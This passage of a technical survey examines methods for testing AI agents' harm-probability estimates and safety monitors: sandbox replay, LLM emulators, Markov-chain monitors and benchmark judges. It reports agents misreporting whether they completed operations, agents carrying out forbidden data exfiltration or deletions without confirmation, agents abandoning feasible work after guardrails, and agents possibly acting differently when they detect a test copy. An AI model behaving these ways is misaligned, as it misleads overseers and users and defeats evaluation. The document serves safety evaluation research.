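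Another option is to run the blocked action in a copy of the environment, where it can't hurt anyone. *AgentGuard* (2026) evaluates a set of rules for coding agents by comparing guarded runs with runs of the same agent without the rules. It counts a safety gain when the rules prevented an abnormal action that occurred in the unguarded run. Of 300 guarded runs, 55 lost harmless work, often because the agent gave up on a feasible task after a rule had stopped it. A record of blocked actions alone would not show this loss. But an agent may act differently in a second run, so the unguarded run may not include the action that the rules blocked in the guarded run.

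*ReplayRCA* (2026) studies the decision before a single irreversible action. An AI supervisor watches an agent in a simulated back office and may replace one pending action in the whole run, after which the agent continues alone. The benchmark penalizes the supervisor both for disrupting an agent that was going to succeed and for letting an agent make a mistake. Scoring this requires knowing how the run would have gone otherwise, which the study measures by replay. All such methods require building a copy that is close enough to the original, but a copy usually leaves out the people who would have noticed a problem such as a missing file.

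The easiest remedy is to ask for the probability of harm if the action runs and nobody checks it, as in the trash-folder example. The wording matters because an agent asked "Given that this action runs, how likely is harm?" may reason that reviewers mostly let safe actions through, so an action that runs is probably safe. In the 1,000-action example, the correct answer to that question is 8.75%, which is $P(Y=1\mid R=1)$. A reviewer needs the probability of harm if the action runs whatever she would have decided, $P(Y^{\mathrm{run}}=1)$, which is 20%. An agent that understands the review process well will give different answers to the two questions.

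Asking the agent for $P(Y^{\mathrm{run}}=1)$, the probability of harm if the action runs, is easy, but the tester still needs outcomes to compare it with. These have to come from unchecked actions, with weights, or from running the actions in a copy of the environment.

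## Running the action in a copy of the environment

In a copy of the environment, a tester can see the outcome of an action that nobody would allow on the real system, and can see it more than once. Suppose an agent states a 30% chance that moving an old directory to the trash will end in permanent loss. To check this, the tester would:

1. save the state just before the move, including files, accounts, scheduled jobs, and the agent's own context and notes;
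2. load that state into a sandbox and execute the move there;
3. let the agent continue until the task or the deadline ends, with whatever human review the question specified;
4. compare the final state with the saved one under a rule written in advance, such as "a file on this list is gone and no backup contains it";
5. restore the saved state and repeat.

If $k$ of $n$ runs end in harm, $\hat q=k/n$ estimates how often harm follows this action from this state. As with any repeated state, the estimate reflects what varies between runs, such as the agent's later choices, but not uncertainty about whether the owner needs the files, which is the same in every run.

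### One run or many

Suppose the directory matters to its owner, and after moving it the agent empties the trash in 30% of runs. A single run ends in either harm or no harm, so its label is always far from 30%. In the 70% of runs that end without harm, the Brier score for that run is better for an agent that says 10% than for one that correctly says 30%.

| Runs from the saved state | Chance that the agent saying 10% scores better | Chance of a tie |
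|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0% |
| 10 | 15% | 23% |
| 50 | 4% | 4% |

Even many runs leave some noise. If $q$ is the true frequency and $p$ the stated probability, the expected squared distance between $p$ and the observed share is

$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[(p-\hat q)^2\bigr]=(p-q)^2+\frac{q(1-q)}{n}.$$

With ten runs, an agent whose stated probability is exactly right can still have an expected squared error of 0.021, because the observed frequency of harm varies by chance. Subtracting $\hat q(1-\hat q)/(n-1)$, where $\hat q$ is the fraction of the $n$ runs that caused harm, removes this noise on average.

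For a fixed number of runs, testing more actions once each can measure calibration more precisely than repeating fewer actions. Suppose an agent gives a 10% probability of harm to a group of actions, half of which carry no risk and half a 20% risk. Running 1,000 different actions once each estimates the group's frequency of harm with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, while running 50 actions 20 times each gives a standard error of 1.7 points. But single runs can't show that the group mixes safe actions with risky ones. Twenty runs per action can, because an action with a 20% risk gets through all of them without harm only about 1% of the time.

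### Checking the system instead of the agent's report

The label should come from the state of the system, because an agent can be wrong about what it did. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave agents running on six models instructions that a careful agent should refuse, on a real Ubuntu operating system that they restored for each case. A program inspected the system, for example by checking whether the firewall was on, and a language model compared the findings with patterns the researchers had written for that case. Another copy of the language model read only the instruction and the agent's final reply, and judged whether the agent claimed to have followed the instruction.

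The two judgements disagreed in 8.0% to 10.0% of cases, depending on the model. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | The operation happened | The operation did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reply claims completion | 37.5% | 4.9% |
| Reply does not claim completion | 3.2% | 54.5% |

A tester who relied on the replies would record a frequency of 42.4%, close to the 40.6% from the system check. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total, but 8.1% of the labels are wrong, which distorts any measure of discrimination.

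Zhang and colleagues describe the 3.2% as refusals by agents that had already carried out the operation. But their labeling rule also includes agents that agreed and never confirmed that they had finished. Some of these agents may have done the job without reporting back.

Two annotators also labeled each of 351 cases by hand, and the authors settled any disagreements between them. Against these labels, the system check was wrong in 2.0% of cases and the judgement of the reply in 4.0%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a 2% error rate cannot explain why the two methods disagree in 8% to 10% of cases. But a mistake by either method can create a false disagreement. In the worst case, where every mistake did so, only 2% to 4% of cases would be real disagreements. A 2% error rate is also harmless only when the event is common. If an action causes harm 1% of the time, a check that gives false labels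 2% of the time would produce more false labels than there are real harms.

Restoring the system can fail too, as it did in 2.8% of the hand-checked cases. If a deleted file is still missing when the next run starts, a rule that checks only the final state will attribute the deletion to the next run. Comparing the state before and after each run avoids this.

Zhang and colleagues ran every case three times. In ten cases where the instruction was to send data out, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. A single run of so few cases could have given a very different rate. These rates measure how often the forbidden operation took place, and only some of those operations would hurt anybody.

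### Predictions scored against a single recorded run

Most agent data contain only one continuation per state, the one the agent took. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tests seven prediction models on data of this kind from two simulated environments: HarnessAudit, which has office workflows that limit the tools and data each role may use, and IS-Bench, which has household chores. Each model read an action and the history before it, then answered yes or no to whether the action at a given horizon would break a safety rule, and named the rule. Horizon 1 is the current action, and horizon 6 is the fifth action after it. The household tests stop at horizon 3.

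The label at each horizon covers only that record and is not cumulative. In the study's example, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a summary, publishes a version containing personal identifiers, and acknowledges the result, so the labels are 0, 0, 1 and 0. A model that predicts the disclosure at horizon 4 instead of horizon 3 gets two answers wrong, with a missed risk at horizon 3 and a false alarm at horizon 4.

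The main finding is that good overall accuracy often went together with poor recall, the share of rule-breaking actions that the model flagged. This can happen when risks are rare. For example, if 50 of 1,000 records are risky and a model flags 20 of them along with 10 harmless ones, it is 96% accurate but misses 60% of the risks. A model that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate. In the office tests, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate at horizon 6 when it predicted the run step by step than when it judged the distant action directly, but it caught fewer of the risks.

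Recall also fell beyond the first horizon for several models, sometimes sharply, while accuracy stayed fairly steady. But recall stayed comparatively stable when Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agent environments, judged directly, and some of the household results recovered at later horizons.

The decline may well be a weakness of current prediction models, as the researchers believe, but recall would probably fall even for a perfect forecaster. If the agent publishes the identifiers in 30% of possible continuations from some state, a forecaster who must answer yes or no and wants to be right as often as possible will say no. The test then counts a missed risk whenever the recorded continuation is one of the 30%. Possible continuations differ more the further ahead the action is, so more of the risks will be of this kind. Running several continuations from each state would show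 how much of the decline comes from poor forecasts. Asking for probabilities would also help, because a forecaster who said 30% would be right, and yes-or-no answers can't be tested for calibration.

The horizons also cover different sets of actions, because the test leaves out steps that would fall after the end of a run. Horizon 6 therefore includes only runs that went on for at least five more actions. The researchers also tested each model with the full rules for the task and with less specific ones, either rules drawn from a set of training tasks or, for household chores only, general safety advice. Full rules could improve recall. Without them, a model can correctly predict that the agent will send a file to a colleague and still get the label wrong because it doesn't know that the colleague's role has no access to the file.

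### Testing one action and stopping there

In one condition of the same study, a program ran each action in a separate copy of the current state before the agent could take it, so nobody had to predict the result. The program checked the result against the safety rules and returned the findings to the agent, which had to revise the action if the check failed. The table compares this condition with no check and with a check by a prediction model. It uses the benchmark's safety score for office tasks, where 100 means that the agent crossed no boundary on tools, data or information flow.

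| Agent's model | No check | Check by a prediction model | Check by running the action in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 73.8 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 82.4 |

Running the action scored clearly better than predicting its result for only one of the three models. The differences for the other two are too small to mean much. The researchers measured Qwen3.5-27B without any check three times, for different comparisons, and got 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so scores can differ by two points by chance. Violations remained with all three models even though the sandbox had tested individual actions.

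That is unsurprising, because the sandbox covered only one step at a time. To label whether harm occurs before the run ends, the tester has to let the agent continue in the copy.

Without any check, an agent in this study used about 135,000 tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure usage) per office task. At that rate, fifty complete runs would use about 6.7 million tokens to produce one frequency to compare with one stated probability, though continuations that start late in a task would use fewer.

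The safety score also doesn't indicate whether the labels behind a check were right, because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. When the researchers reversed the prediction model's verdicts, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the sandbox, while its score for completing tasks fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

### Fitting a model to past runs

A monitoring program that must respond before the agent acts does not have time to run fifty continuations. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a simple statistical model to recorded runs and uses it to compute the probability of harm. *SafetyDrift* did something similar with five fixed risk levels. In ProbGuard, experts choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and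 whether it has been away for too long.

Each combination of answers is an abstract state. The program counts how often the recorded runs move from one abstract state to another. In one example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" ended with the stove on, which gives a probability of 16.8%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The table shows a small chain with invented probabilities.

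| Current state | Stove on, in kitchen | Stove on, away | Away too long (unsafe) | Stove off, task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove on, in kitchen | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Stove on, away | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

Let $r(s)$ be the chance of ever reaching the unsafe state from state $s$. It is 1 in the unsafe state and 0 once the task is finished. Everywhere else it is the average over the possible next states:

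$$r(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,r(s').$$

Solving the two equations gives 11% for a robot in the kitchen and 22% for one that is away. These are probabilities of harm over the whole run, which the chain computes from short-term frequencies. The risk at the next step alone is 0% and 10%, respectively. ProbGuard intervenes when $1-r(s)$, the probability of staying safe, falls below a threshold. The method uses data efficiently because each recorded run contributes to the estimate for every state it passes through.

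Some moves are possible but never appear in the recordings. To avoid calling them impossible, Wang and colleagues add one imaginary observation for every permitted move:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s)=\frac{n_{ss'}+1}{n_s+k_s},$$

where $n_{ss'}$ counts the moves from $s$ to $s'$, $n_s$ counts all moves from $s$, and $k_s$ is the number of permitted next states. This matters a great deal for rare harms. If the runs left a state 30 times, never for the unsafe state, and five next states are permitted, the estimated chance of harm at the next step is 1 in 35, or 2.9%. That number comes from the formula and the list of permitted moves, since nobody observed any harm. Without the imaginary observations it would be 0%, which 30 moves can't establish either.

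Wang and colleagues give a statistical guarantee that holds once there are enough recorded runs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated chance of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat P(\text{safe})-P(\text{safe})|\le\varepsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\delta .$$

For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, they calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In their second application, a driving simulator, including the imaginary observations would require impractically many runs, so they omit them. They then need only 185 to 1,016 runs, but the guarantee covers a single safety property instead of all the properties one might check.

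They used 30 runs per scenario in their experiments, so the guarantee does not apply to the results. They acknowledge this and say they wanted to see whether the monitor is useful with little data. For comparison, repeating an action from a saved state allows its harm probability to be estimated without a Markov chain. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on errors in observed frequencies, 185 independent runs are enough to estimate any one frequency to within 10 points with 95% confidence, and 30 runs give a margin of 25 points. Even a 10-point margin is wide for harm probabilities, since it doesn't separate a risk of 0.5% from one of 10%.

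The guarantee covers only sampling error, not error from what the abstract states leave out, as Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose the abstract state is "directory in the trash, no backup". In half the runs that reach it, the agent has read a note from the owner asking it to keep the files, and it destroys them 2% of the time. In the other half, it has read no such note and destroys them 18% of the time. The chain gives 10% in both cases. More recorded runs would make the 10% more precise but no less wrong for either kind of run. If a tester scored an agent's stated probabilities against this number, an agent that took the note into account would look badly calibrated.

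Wang and colleagues' tests don't establish their claim that their probabilities are well calibrated. In the driving simulator, they measured how early the monitor warned on runs that ended in a violation and how often it raised false alarms on runs that didn't. When the monitor was set to intervene if the chance of staying safe fell below 30%, it raised no false alarms. At 50% it flagged 75% of the safe scenarios, and at 70% it flagged all of them. Sorting runs by outcome, as in DreamGuard's tests, shows how well a threshold works, but not how often a violation follows when the chain gives it, say, a 40% chance.

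### How closely test environments resemble real ones

The frequency of harm in a copy of the environment is useful only if the copy behaves like the original. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) classified 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave. They classed 34 as sandboxed, four as containerized, one as live, and one as using a language model that replaces the tools. In 28 of the 40, fixed rules determine whether the agent behaved safely.

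"Sandboxed" here covers more than copies of real environments. It includes AgentHarm, whose 104 tools are synthetic, so an agent that sends an email there uses a function written for the test. Only the four containerized benchmarks, which run real tools in isolation, and the live benchmark come close to the procedure described above. The use of synthetic tools may also explain why so many of the benchmarks can be scored by rule, since checking whether the agent called a forbidden function is much easier than writing a rule for every way a real file system can be damaged.

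Li and colleagues claim that more realistic environments consistently produce higher unsafe rates than less realistic ones that test similar risks. If so, an agent calibrated in a simple copy will understate harm in real use. The odds correction for a different base rate would not fully fix this, because the agent's behaviour would change along with the mix of cases. The claim is plausible, since real tools offer more ways to cause damage, but the evidence comes from only five realistic benchmarks, which differ from the others in their tasks, models and definitions of "unsafe". OpenAgentSafety, a containerized benchmark, found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave an opportunity for it. Agents averaged a safety score of only 30.4% on Agent-SafetyBench, which uses neither containers nor live systems. A better test would run the same tasks at two levels of realism. RAS-Eval,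 another of the 40 benchmarks, would allow this because it supports both simulated and real tools.

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and asked whether the benchmarks rank the models alike. They measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when the models' average ranks are all the same. They found $W=0.10$ with $p=0.94$, meaning that unrelated rankings would agree at least this much 94% of the time. In fact, four unrelated rankings have an average $W$ of 0.25. The average correlation between two of the rankings is

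$$\bar r=\frac{4W-1}{3}=-0.2,$$

so a model that did well on one benchmark tended, if anything, to do slightly worse on another.

A check with twelve models and four benchmarks is small, but it can rule out strong agreement. A $W$ of about 0.45, or an average correlation of 0.26, would have been statistically significant, so a clear common ranking would probably have shown up. One benchmark tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, two test whether they resist instructions hidden in data, and one tests whether they break constraints to reach a target. The benchmarks also differ in realism, tools and scoring, and four are too few to show which difference explains the disagreement. Models with similar scores can also swap ranks by chance. A ranking of models doesn't measure calibration either, because two environments could rank twelve models identically and still give very different frequencies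 of harm. The check suggests that a harm frequency measured on one benchmark is a poor guide to the frequency on another.

Agents may also behave differently if they can tell they are in a copy. Li and colleagues list this among the risks that benchmarks should address and point out that few tests examine it in settings that resemble real use.

### Harms that a copy leaves out

A copy contains files, accounts and programs, but not the people whom the action would affect. The tester can omit these people, write fixed replies for them or have a language model play them. Running the action in a copy is safe only if the copy is isolated from real systems, and some test environments turned out to be connected to them.

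| Action | What the copy can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a shared directory | Which files are gone, and whether a backup restores them | Whether somebody needs them next month and has no other version |
| Email a customer's address to the wrong person | That the message left, and what it contained | Whether the recipient misuses the address |
| Make a duplicate payment | The balance of a test account | Whether the payee returns the money, and what the payer can't afford meanwhile |
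| Publish a wrong opening time | The text on the page | Who reads it and misses an appointment |
| Restart a server | How long the service is down | What its users were doing at the time |

The tester can easily narrow some of these gaps. Moving the copy's clock forward makes scheduled jobs run and backups expire, which reproduces some of what would happen in the "seven days after you delete this directory". The tester can also use a list of needed files in place of the owners, but then the tester decides how much harm there is to find. The copy still can't show what other people would later choose to do, including choices that would have prevented the harm.

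The usual solution is to replace the harm with an earlier event that can occur in the copy, such as "a message containing personal data left the system". This is reasonable as long as the agent's stated probability refers to the same event. Suppose such a message leaves the system in 30% of runs, and 1 in 50 of these messages leads to misuse. The probability of misuse is then 0.6%, but the tester has to get the 1-in-50 figure from outside the copy. If the tester asked the agent about misuse and scored its answer against the 30%, a correct answer of 0.6% would look fifty times too low.

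## Outcomes predicted by a language model

Many systems that an agent might use, such as a hospital's records or a bank's payment system, are hard to copy into a sandbox for testing, and often only the owner could do it. An emulator avoids this work by having a language model write the tool's responses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists three cases where real execution isn't feasible: irreversible operations, private systems and tools with no public implementation.

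Emulation also lets researchers test agents in many situations without building the tools. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran several agents in an existing emulator with 144 test cases and 311 tools, which produced 934 trajectories. A language model flagged 524 of them (56%) as containing a risky action. That 56% is not a frequency of harm, because another model made up the tools' responses and the flags are only the first model's opinion.

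*SafeSearch* (2025) tests search agents in simulation because manipulating real search rankings could hurt other users. It warns that its failure rate measures how susceptible agents are under controlled conditions and doesn't directly estimate how often deployed agents fail.

### How an emulator works

An emulator reads a description $c$ of the environment, the history of actions and responses, and the agent's latest action $a_t$. It then writes the next response:

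$$\hat o_{t+1}=f(c,\;o_{\le t},\;a_{\le t}).$$

The description can include the available tools, the starting state (installed programs, files, accounts) and a few example exchanges. If an agent deletes an old directory, the emulator might reply "Deleted 214 files". In this simple form, nothing keeps track of which files remain, so if the agent lists the directory ten steps later, the emulator has to infer from the history that it was deleted.

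Other emulators keep an explicit state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) prompts the model to read the stored state, decide which entries the action changes, and submit those changes with the exact text the agent will see. A tester can then check the final state with a rule, as in a sandbox.

### Correct responses with the wrong state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how often emulators get the response and the state right. Its 400 samples come from 167 small software environments, such as a fund-management system and a login service, in which every tool is a working Python program. For each sample, a model received the tool's code, the tool call and the complete state before the call, and had to write the tool's response and list every change to the state. The researchers compared both with the result of running the code and counted only exact matches. The table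 shows the lowest and highest scores among seven models.

| Fields changed by the action | Samples | Response correct | State correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 66–84% | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |
| Any change | 300 | 12–82% | 10–23% |

The lowest response scores mostly reflect formatting, because two models often returned the message without the structure around it. Formatting doesn't explain the state scores. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily with the number of changes, because some of the largest updates are repetitive. For instance, one call blocks ten consecutive dates in a calendar, and once a model has the pattern, it only needs to list the dates.

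The response often gave no sign that the state was wrong. Liu and colleagues report that in four of the models, 50% to 64% of the state errors on actions with three or more changes came with a fully correct response. The share works out higher from their own breakdown, at 61% to 79% for actions with three to six changes. An agent in such an environment would get the right message and carry on, and a judge that read only the messages would also miss the error.

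Emulators are nearly perfect when nothing changes, but they are weakest on actions that change state. This is a problem for harm labels because harm usually is a change of state, such as a deleted file, an outsider gaining access, or money leaving an account. Suppose an agent shares a folder, and the real tool would also create a public link. An emulator could return "Folder shared", as the real tool would, but leave the link out of its state. A rule that looks for public links would then label the run harmless.

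Omissions of this kind are common. When an action with three or more changes should have added something new to the state, the models left it out in 68% to 79% of the failures. They also rejected valid actions. For example, an agent submitted three wildlife observations that the real tool accepted, but four models rejected them, one as duplicates and three because they mistook valid latitudes for invalid ones. If an emulator rejects a destructive command that the real system would carry out, the harm will not appear in the record.

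Errors in the other direction occur too. DeepSeek-V3.2 invented an analysis of a second company's shares when it was asked to analyse only one company's. But omissions and invented refusals both make harm look rarer than it is, so an emulated frequency of harm may well be too low.

### Whether a harm label needs the whole state

An exact match is a much stricter test than a harm label requires. In one *EnvSimBench* sample, checking a one-time login code changes five fields. Six of the seven models wrote the correct response, but none got the whole state right. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five changes and failed only because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. Six models would have given the right label if harm meant that the code had been used up, but only three if it meant that the verification had gone through.

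Some fields are impossible to predict because the tool reads a clock or generates an identifier when it runs. Liu and colleagues found such fields in 23% to 28% of the failed predictions for actions with three or more changes, in the six models for which they report this. Counting all those failures as correct would raise accuracy on these actions only from 8–19% to 30–42%, so most of the errors must have another cause.

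The main results also come from models that answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning on, state accuracy on actions that changed something was 19% to 25%. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19%, and no other model gained more than 2.5 points. Training helped somewhat more. A small model trained on 6,230 executed examples correctly predicted 80% of actions with one change, compared with 36% to 72% for the seven large models. It correctly predicted only 2% of actions with five changes.

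The test was easier than ordinary emulation in one respect, because the models had the tool's code and the full state. An emulator that has only the tool's description and the history must also reconstruct the state. Several of the seven models now have newer versions, which may do better.

So an emulator's state errors are only a partial guide to errors in its harm labels. A harm that depends on one field, such as whether a file still exists, is much easier to emulate than one that depends on a chain of side effects. How often emulators get the deciding field right is unknown. Someone could test this with the benchmark's data by writing a harm rule for each environment, applying it to the emulated and executed states, and counting how often the labels agree.

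### Emulated runs compared with real ones

*Qwen-AgentWorld* scores emulators more leniently. It compares 2,170 emulated responses with real ones, and a language model rates each on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The emulators could use extended reasoning. The best emulator, which the Qwen team had trained to emulate using recorded interactions, averaged 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3. Factual accuracy received the lowest scores of the five.

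The judge reasonably does not penalize wrong timestamps. It also accepts any plausible contents for files that existed before the run, since an emulator has no access to them. This leniency can hide errors that change whether an action is harmful. For example, emailing an old spreadsheet to a supplier is harmful if it lists patients but not if it lists office furniture, and the judge would accept either as plausible.

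The Qwen team also used programs to check specific abilities, including whether predicted terminal output reflected earlier changes, such as a file that the agent wrote and later read. The best of 15 models passed 56% of the tests of this ability. A common way for an agent to do damage is to delete something that is needed later, so this weakness matters for predicting harm over a whole run.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to emulate environments, using tens of thousands of recorded trajectories for each environment. They then had seven agents attempt tasks in both the emulated and real environments, and compared whole runs. The table shows the results for one of their two emulators.

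| Environment | Average success, real | Average success, emulated | Largest gap for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 61.5% | 58.2% | 12 points |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 45.4% | 42.1% | 20 points |
| TextWorld (text games) | 99.5% | 99.9% | 3 points |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 30.2% | 21.8% | 18 points |

In SciWorld, the average success rates on real and emulated tasks are close only because errors in opposite directions cancel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 66% of real tasks and 46% of emulated ones, while GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 37% of real tasks and 50% of emulated ones. A calibration test requires the frequency for one particular agent, and here the emulated estimate of that frequency could be off by 20 points.

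The emulator ranked the agents more accurately than it estimated their success rates. The rank correlation between real and emulated success rates is 0.93 in WebShop and 0.96 in ALFWorld, but only 0.68 in SciWorld.

The researchers also replayed the actions from emulated runs in the real environment. In WebShop, GPT-4o succeeded in 29.4% of tasks when it acted directly in the real environment, but its replayed actions succeeded in only 16.5%. This gap almost disappeared when the emulator started from real search results. A tester who can't execute an action may still be able to copy real data, such as a directory listing, into the emulator's starting state.

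None of these comparisons concerns harm. The closest is an experiment in which agents in WebShop emulated a purchase before making it, because a purchase there ends the task and can't be undone. With up to two of these checks, every agent succeeded more often, by 1 to 16 points. But the experiment counted an order for the wrong item as a failed task, not as harm, and no one seems to have published how often emulated and executed runs get the same harm label.

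Emulated and real runs may agree less often on harm than on success. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes how emulators diverge from reality when an agent reaches states absent from their training. Dangerous actions are rare in recorded runs, so an emulator trained on those runs gets few examples of their consequences. In *From Word to World*, emulated runs transferred worst for weak agents, whose behaviour differed most from the training data. Training on runs from several agents raised the transfer rate for the weakest agent in SciWorld from 49% to 81% of its real success rate. Adding runs in which agents did damage might similarly improve predictions of harm.

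### When the agent and the emulator make the same mistake

Suppose an agent and an emulator run on the same language model, and the model underestimates how often people still need old directories. Real deletions cause a loss 10% of the time, but the agent estimates 2%. The emulator, which has to generate what happens to the owners, also produces a loss in 2% of runs. Checked against the emulator, the agent looks perfectly calibrated, although its estimate is five times too low.

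With $p$ for the stated probability, $m$ for the emulated frequency and $q$ for the real one,

$$p-q=(p-m)+(m-q).$$

The emulated test measures only $p-m$, the difference between two outputs of the same model. The emulator's own error, $m-q$, never shows up. As a result, an agent that knows the true risk gets a worse score:

| Agent's answer | Brier score on emulated outcomes (2% harm) | Brier score on real outcomes (10% harm) |
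|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0964 |
| 10% | 0.0260 | 0.0900 |

If a developer trained the agent on the emulated outcomes, training would push its answers towards 2%.

An agent and an emulator that use the same model won't necessarily make the same mistake. Tang and colleagues found that models recognized over 98% of risks in short abstract descriptions and 60% to 88% in full trajectories. When the models acted as agents in the same situations, a model judged their actions completely safe only 5% to 26% of the time. The researchers used this gap to build a checker from the agent's own model, and it caught many of the agent's risky actions. An emulator might likewise write consequences that the agent didn't foresee. But if the agent states a 2% probability of harm and an emulator using the same model produces 10%, the test shows only that the model is inconsistent, not which number is right.

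Using a different model for the emulator helps only to a limited extent, because different models can make the same mistakes. In the wildlife example, the three models that rejected valid latitudes came from three different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. Two models with no known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

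Asking several models and taking the majority answer doesn't solve this either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These were exam-like questions, so the figures may not apply to emulation. Still, if several emulators all predict a 2% risk, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

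### Ranking actions and finding ways to fail

An emulator can be useful even if its frequencies are wrong. If it reports a fifth of the true risk for every action, it still ranks the actions correctly, so a tester could use it to measure discrimination. This works only if its errors are similar across actions. *EnvSimBench* reports that emulators are much worse at simulating actions with several side effects, so in a mixed set they could rank these as less risky than simpler actions that are safer. This problem is less likely in comparisons within one type of action, such as deletions with and without a backup.

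Emulators are also good for finding ways an agent can cause harm. A single emulated run in which the agent emails a salary file to a supplier justifies trying the same situation in a sandbox. If the emulator was wrong, the tester has wasted one sandbox run. The tester can also set up unusual conditions. For example, a prompt in *Qwen-AgentWorld* specifies a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space and an installation that fails halfway through. Because the tester chooses how often such conditions occur, the share of these runs that end in harm doesn't estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

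*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) recommends treating simulations as uncertain hypotheses and checking several possibilities instead of looking for confirmation. A simulated run without harm is especially suspect, because the emulator may have left out a side effect that would have caused harm.

### Correcting the frequency with a sample of real executions

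*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that when real interaction is expensive, agents should be tested mostly in a simulator, with occasional real runs to validate the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real robot trials with many simulated ones, using a formula called prediction-powered inference that would work for harm too.

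The tester emulates a large number $N$ of actions. For a further $n$ actions, the tester both emulates and executes each one. With $f$ for the emulated label and $Y$ for the executed one, the corrected frequency is

$$\hat q=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The first term is the emulated frequency, and the second is the emulator's average error on the actions that also ran. This is the doubly robust estimator used earlier for blocked actions. Here the emulator predicts the harm, and the actions that run are chosen at random.

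The correction removes the bias of any emulator, but the precision depends on how often the emulator is right about individual actions. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}.$$

Suppose a tester emulates 10,000 deletions and both emulates and executes another 400, of which 40 end in a loss.

| Emulator | Harms it catches, of 40 | False alarms, of 360 | Emulated frequency | Corrected frequency | 95% margin |
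|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses most harms | 8 | 0 | 2% | 10% | ±2.7 points |
| Usually right | 32 | 8 | 10% | 10% | ±2.0 points |
| Often wrong | 20 | 60 | 20% | 10% | ±4.3 points |
| None, only the 400 executions | | | | 10% | ±2.9 points |

The emulator that makes the same mistake as the agent no longer harms the estimate, but its 10,000 emulated runs add almost nothing to the 400 executions. Using the emulator that is usually right improves the estimate about as much as doubling the number of executions would. Using the one that is often wrong makes the estimate less precise than leaving it out.

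A calibration test needs a corrected frequency for each stated probability, so the tester has to execute a sample of the actions that the agent rated at 2%, another of those it rated at 10%, and so on. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same formula for robots, selects the cases for real trials uniformly at random. If a tester executed only the actions that looked safe in emulation, the correction would miss the emulator's errors on the others.

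## Harm labels from human annotators and model judges

An emulator at least produces a consequence that a tester can check, whereas many safety benchmarks rely on opinion. A person or a model judge reads the transcript of a run alongside a rule and labels the agent's conduct safe or unsafe.

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the full trajectory, the state of the simulated tools and criteria written for that scenario. In one scenario, an assistant has to list old files that the owner might want to remove, and may not delete anything without explicit confirmation. A message then urges it to remove the largest batch and not get stuck on item-by-item confirmation. The agent deletes the files, and the judge labels the run unsafe regardless of whether anyone would have missed them.

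The label "unsafe" can be broader still. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long tasks with simulated tools, counts wasteful planning as one of its nine risks. It also treats acting on an unverified assumption as unsafe, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly can still fail.

A label for conduct should also not depend on hindsight. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests chat assistants on everyday tasks, such as preparing salad on a board that held raw chicken earlier. Its judge assesses each reply against what the user had revealed by then. This is fair to the assistant because reasonable advice can turn out badly. A label for harm must instead reflect what happened, including things the assistant could not have known.

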